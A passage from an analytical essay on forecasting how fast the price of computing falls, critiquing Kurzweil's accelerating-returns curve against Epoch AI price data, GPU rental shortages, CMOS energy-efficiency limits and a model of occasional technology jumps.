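The method can compare two technologies, though. Suppose a new processor costs ten times as much per operation as an AI chip, and both get cheaper at the current rate of 49% a year. With 20 years of price data for each, the formula gives the new processor a 16% chance of being cheaper after ten years, but only about a 1.5% chance of being 16 times cheaper. The much lower chance of a wide lead fits the history of transistors and integrated circuits. A real new processor would have a much shorter price record, so both percentages would be less certain.

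### When one technology replaces another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, when another takes over. He counted five technologies by then: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would come next, and he also named optical and quantum computing as possible successors.

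Kurzweil also believed that progress was speeding up. In his data, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. His explanation was that better computers help engineers design still better ones, and that people keep spending more on them. In his model, the yearly percentage gain is proportional to total spending on computing. If spending grows exponentially, so does the rate of progress, and the result is "double exponential" growth. (The formula he derives grows only with the square of time in the exponent, which is slower, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

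The model assumes that improvements never become harder to find. That looks wrong, because the world spends far more on computing now than it did in the 1990s, yet the price is falling more slowly.

His S-curves are in doubt too. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews long records of individual technologies and finds that they mostly improve at steady exponential rates, while S-curves fit only short stretches of noisy data. If so, a decade of slow progress in chips doesn't show that silicon is near its limits or that a successor is due.

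The investor Steve Jurvetson has kept Kurzweil's chart up to date. His *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) shows computation per dollar improving by a factor of 10^21, or tenfold every six years on average. He recommends assuming the same for the next 20 years, which would make computing about 1,900 times cheaper. But the chart shows only the leading machine of each period, and leaves out everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. Choosing the leading machines in hindsight makes the shift from one technology to the next look smoother than it was. One point on the chart is a prediction for a future chip from the company Mythic.

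The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) draws a much bolder conclusion from Kurzweil's chart. It argues that forecasters who find doubling times of two to three years have measured only one technology, the GPU, as it starts to level off. Computing would be about ten times cheaper by 2030 if it followed the ordinary exponential trend, but about 1,000 times cheaper if it followed the accelerating curve. The author doesn't know what would cause such a fall, but thinks it unwise to assume that a curve that has held for 123 years will stop holding.

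The figure of 1,000 is high even for that curve. The author fitted it by eye, and Kurzweil's own formula gives a factor of about 260 between 2023 and 2030. The post also claims that an exponential extrapolation over a decade would have been too pessimistic at any time in the past century. Nordhaus's figures contradict this, because the price of computing fell more than twice as fast in the 1950s as in the 1960s.

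Several commenters objected. One, a former chip designer, found that each hundredfold gain had taken longer than the last: six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012. This suggests that progress is slowing. The author replied that prices could also fall because demand for AI would lead manufacturers to make more chips, at a lower cost per chip. Another commenter pointed to Nvidia's profit margins, but even if Nvidia sold its GPUs at cost, the total cost of computing would fall by less than half.

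### The curves and actual prices

These forecasts can now be compared with what buyers paid. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025.

| Path from early 2023 to the end of 2025 | Gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| Tenfold in seven years | 2.5-fold |
| Kurzweil's formula | 8-fold |
| 1,000-fold in seven years, at a steady rate | 15-fold |
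| Measured by Epoch AI | 2.5-fold |

The exponential forecast has been almost exactly right so far. Epoch AI's measure doesn't count the use of shorter numbers as a gain. Treating a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one might double the measured gain, but it would still fall short of Kurzweil's curve. For computing to become 1,000 times cheaper by mid-2030, the amount a dollar buys would now have to almost quadruple every year.

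The price of computing is even further from Kurzweil's forecast than its rate of decline is. His formula gives about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly 600 times less, or 350 times less after adjusting for inflation since 2001. His formula gives that level for 2017 or 2018. He expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the computing power of a human brain. At the end of 2025, that much computing power cost over $100,000.

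Choosing the cheapest hardware narrows the gap but doesn't close it. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, could perform 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about 4 × 10^14 operations a second per $1,000, or roughly 1/25 of the figure Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023.

Rental prices have since gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October, an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that rents for the B200, a newer chip, had risen 120% since January.

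If the H100's rental price had fallen in line with progress in new chips, it would have dropped by about a third in a year, to $1.14. The actual price was 2.4 times as high. That is an upward shock of almost three standard deviations by Farmer and Lafond's formula, though the two rental prices come from different indexes.

A random-walk forecast made in late 2026 would carry this increase forward indefinitely, which would probably be a mistake. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), the analyst Vlad Galabov blames the increase on shortages of power, memory and chip-making capacity. Shortages usually end, as the flash memory shortage did. If rents returned to their old trend, the price of computing would quickly fall by more than half, without any new technology.

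### How much further silicon can go

Physics limits how efficient ordinary chips can become. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit by adding up the least energy that transistors and wires could use in one operation on 4-bit numbers:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost when one transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch. The second term is the energy lost in charging wires, where C is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of wire per transistor and V the voltage. Each has a wide range of plausible limits:

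| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Wire per transistor (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The low end of Q is not far above the Landauer limit, and the high end allows more energy for reliable switching. For N, Ho and colleagues started from a simple 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high end of N includes control circuits and other overheads, because an H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs.

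Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. They assumed that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, about 207 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

Newer chips have used up some of that room. Epoch AI's figures for a Blackwell site imply that each GPU draws about 1,000 watts, so a B200 performs around 2.2 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule and has room for a further 130-fold gain in efficiency. Vera Rubin's peak rate is 1.8 times as high. Its remaining room is about 75-fold if it draws no more power than a B200, and 130-fold if its power draw has risen in proportion to its speed. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of efficiency every 2.7 years for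 recent GPUs. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 18 years.

The price of computing could fall further than that, because electricity is only about 7% of the cost of a Blackwell site. If every part of the site became a hundred times more efficient and everything except electricity became free, computing would be about 1,400 times cheaper. At one halving every 2.5 years, the price would take 26 years to reach this floor.

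The estimate leaves out most of the energy used to move data. By Ho and colleagues' own figures, reading a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 picojoules, as much as some 530 operations on 16-bit numbers. If a chip spent half its energy on memory, improving everything else could at most double its efficiency, by Amdahl's law.

A higher switching energy would also leave less room for improvement. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected reliable switching to take more than 100 kT, or about 4 × 10^-19 joules, which is still within Ho and colleagues' range. If fast switching needs 2 × 10^-18 joules, twice the top of that range, a Rubin GPU that draws 1,000 watts is already within a factor of about three of the limit for 4-bit numbers, assuming each operation takes 3,000 switches. With 300 switches per operation, there is room for a roughly thirtyfold improvement. The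 remaining room therefore depends as much on how far designers can cut overheads as on the physics of the transistor.

Some researchers think the limit is already close. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), which argues for chips modelled on the brain, puts the floor for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues, among others, but their estimate works out at about 3 femtojoules for 16-bit numbers and 0.2 for 4-bit ones. Rubin's 4-bit operations probably take only 20 to 40 femtojoules, so a floor of 100 can't apply to them.

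The limit doesn't apply to most of the candidates for replacing ordinary chips, because Ho and colleagues excluded reversible circuits, optical links, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory. If silicon does stop improving in the 2040s, a successor will no longer have to catch up with a technology that is still getting better.

### If AI speeds up the research

Many AI researchers expect AI to take over some of the work of designing hardware. Kurzweil's model already has computers speeding up their own improvement, but it doesn't distinguish between research and manufacturing, and AI may speed up one much more than the other.

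For example, suppose a new kind of processor performs a hundred times as many operations per dollar as today's AI chips, but needs seven more years of research and then three years to build factories. Ordinary chips will improve 54-fold in those ten years at their current rate, so the new processor will perform less than twice as many operations per dollar as they do when it goes on sale. If AI made the research ten times faster, the new processor would go on sale after 3.7 years. Ordinary chips would have improved only 4.4-fold by then, so the new processor would be 23 times better, equal to almost eight years of progress at the current rate.

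AI would probably also speed up progress in ordinary chips. If it doubled their rate of progress, they would improve 19-fold in 3.7 years, and the newcomer's advantage would shrink to fivefold. The former chip designer who commented on the LessWrong post expected AI to make real contributions to silicon design by 2030, but thought it would mainly stop progress from slowing.

Automated research makes a sudden fall in the price of computing more likely if it helps new technologies more than established ones. But it could easily help established chips more, making a sudden fall less likely, because they already have factories, mature design software and decades of data.

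### Counting the same change twice

A trend fitted to the long record of computing prices already includes the effects of the moves to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so a forecaster who adds a chance of a jump may be counting some technologies twice. *What Next?* divides a similar record into three periods, with performance per dollar doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate electronic components, and every year after 1985, with many transistors on one chip.

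Few of those changes caused a visible drop in price, so extending the long-run trend means assuming that new technologies will keep arriving. Cotra's path after 2038, for example, already relies on gains that she couldn't name. A forecast based on the trend should allow for the chance that no new technology arrives and the price falls more slowly, as well as the chance of a jump.

Epoch AI's trend for 2023 to 2025 covers only CMOS chips, so adding a jump to it involves no double counting. But three years are far too few to show how long an improvement of 49% a year can last. If that rate continued for 15 years, computing would become about 400 times cheaper, compared with 64 times if the price halved every 2.5 years.

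If jumps contributed to the long-run trend, the rate of ordinary progress is the trend minus their contribution. A 16-fold fall in price is four halvings, so a 2% chance of such a fall each year contributes an average of 0.08 halvings a year. A price that halves every 2.5 years falls by 0.4 halvings a year in total, which leaves 0.32 for ordinary progress, or one halving every 3.1 years.

### A 2% chance each year

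To see how much a possible jump can change a forecast, suppose the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and each year also brings a 2% chance of a 16-fold fall. The 2% is only an illustration.

Over 15 years, ordinary progress makes computing 64 times cheaper. With a 2% chance of a jump each year, the chance of no jump in that time is 0.98^15, or 74%, and the chance of at least one is 26%. One jump would make computing 1,024 times cheaper in total, and two would make it more than 16,000 times cheaper, but the chance of two or more is only 3.5%. The median forecast is still 64-fold, because the chance of no jump is more than half. The 90th percentile is 1,024-fold.

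The last column of the table adds Farmer and Lafond's random errors to the ordinary trend.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one jump | Median fall | 90th percentile | 90th percentile with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 0% | 64-fold | 64-fold | 390-fold |
| 0.5% a year | 7% | 64-fold | 64-fold | 600-fold |
| 2% a year | 26% | 64-fold | 1,024-fold | 2,300-fold |
| 2% a year, trend corrected for double counting | 26% | 28-fold | 446-fold | 1,000-fold |

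(The median column leaves out the random errors.)

A 0.5% annual chance of a jump affects the 95th percentile but not the 90th. Once we include random errors, it also raises the 90th percentile, from 390-fold to 600-fold, though the errors themselves make a much larger difference. A 2% annual chance raises the 90th percentile about sixfold. The last column may overstate the jump's effect somewhat, because Farmer and Lafond's errors already include past breaks in trend.

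An annual chance of 0.5% seems closer to the evidence than 2%. Over a decade, 2% a year compounds to about 18%, while 0.5% compounds to about 5%, near the top of the range suggested by AI Impacts' cases of very large jumps. Smaller jumps, equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate, are more common, but probably less so for a price that is already falling quickly.

The chance of a jump is also unlikely to be the same every year. No product based on any of the four candidates can yet replace a GPU, so a jump in the next few years is improbable. If a jump were impossible for five years and had a 2% chance in each of the following ten, the chance of at least one over the fifteen years would be 18%, compared with 26% if the chance were 2% every year. Without random errors, the 90th percentile would still be 1,024-fold, but AI developers would have the cheaper computing for less of the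 period.
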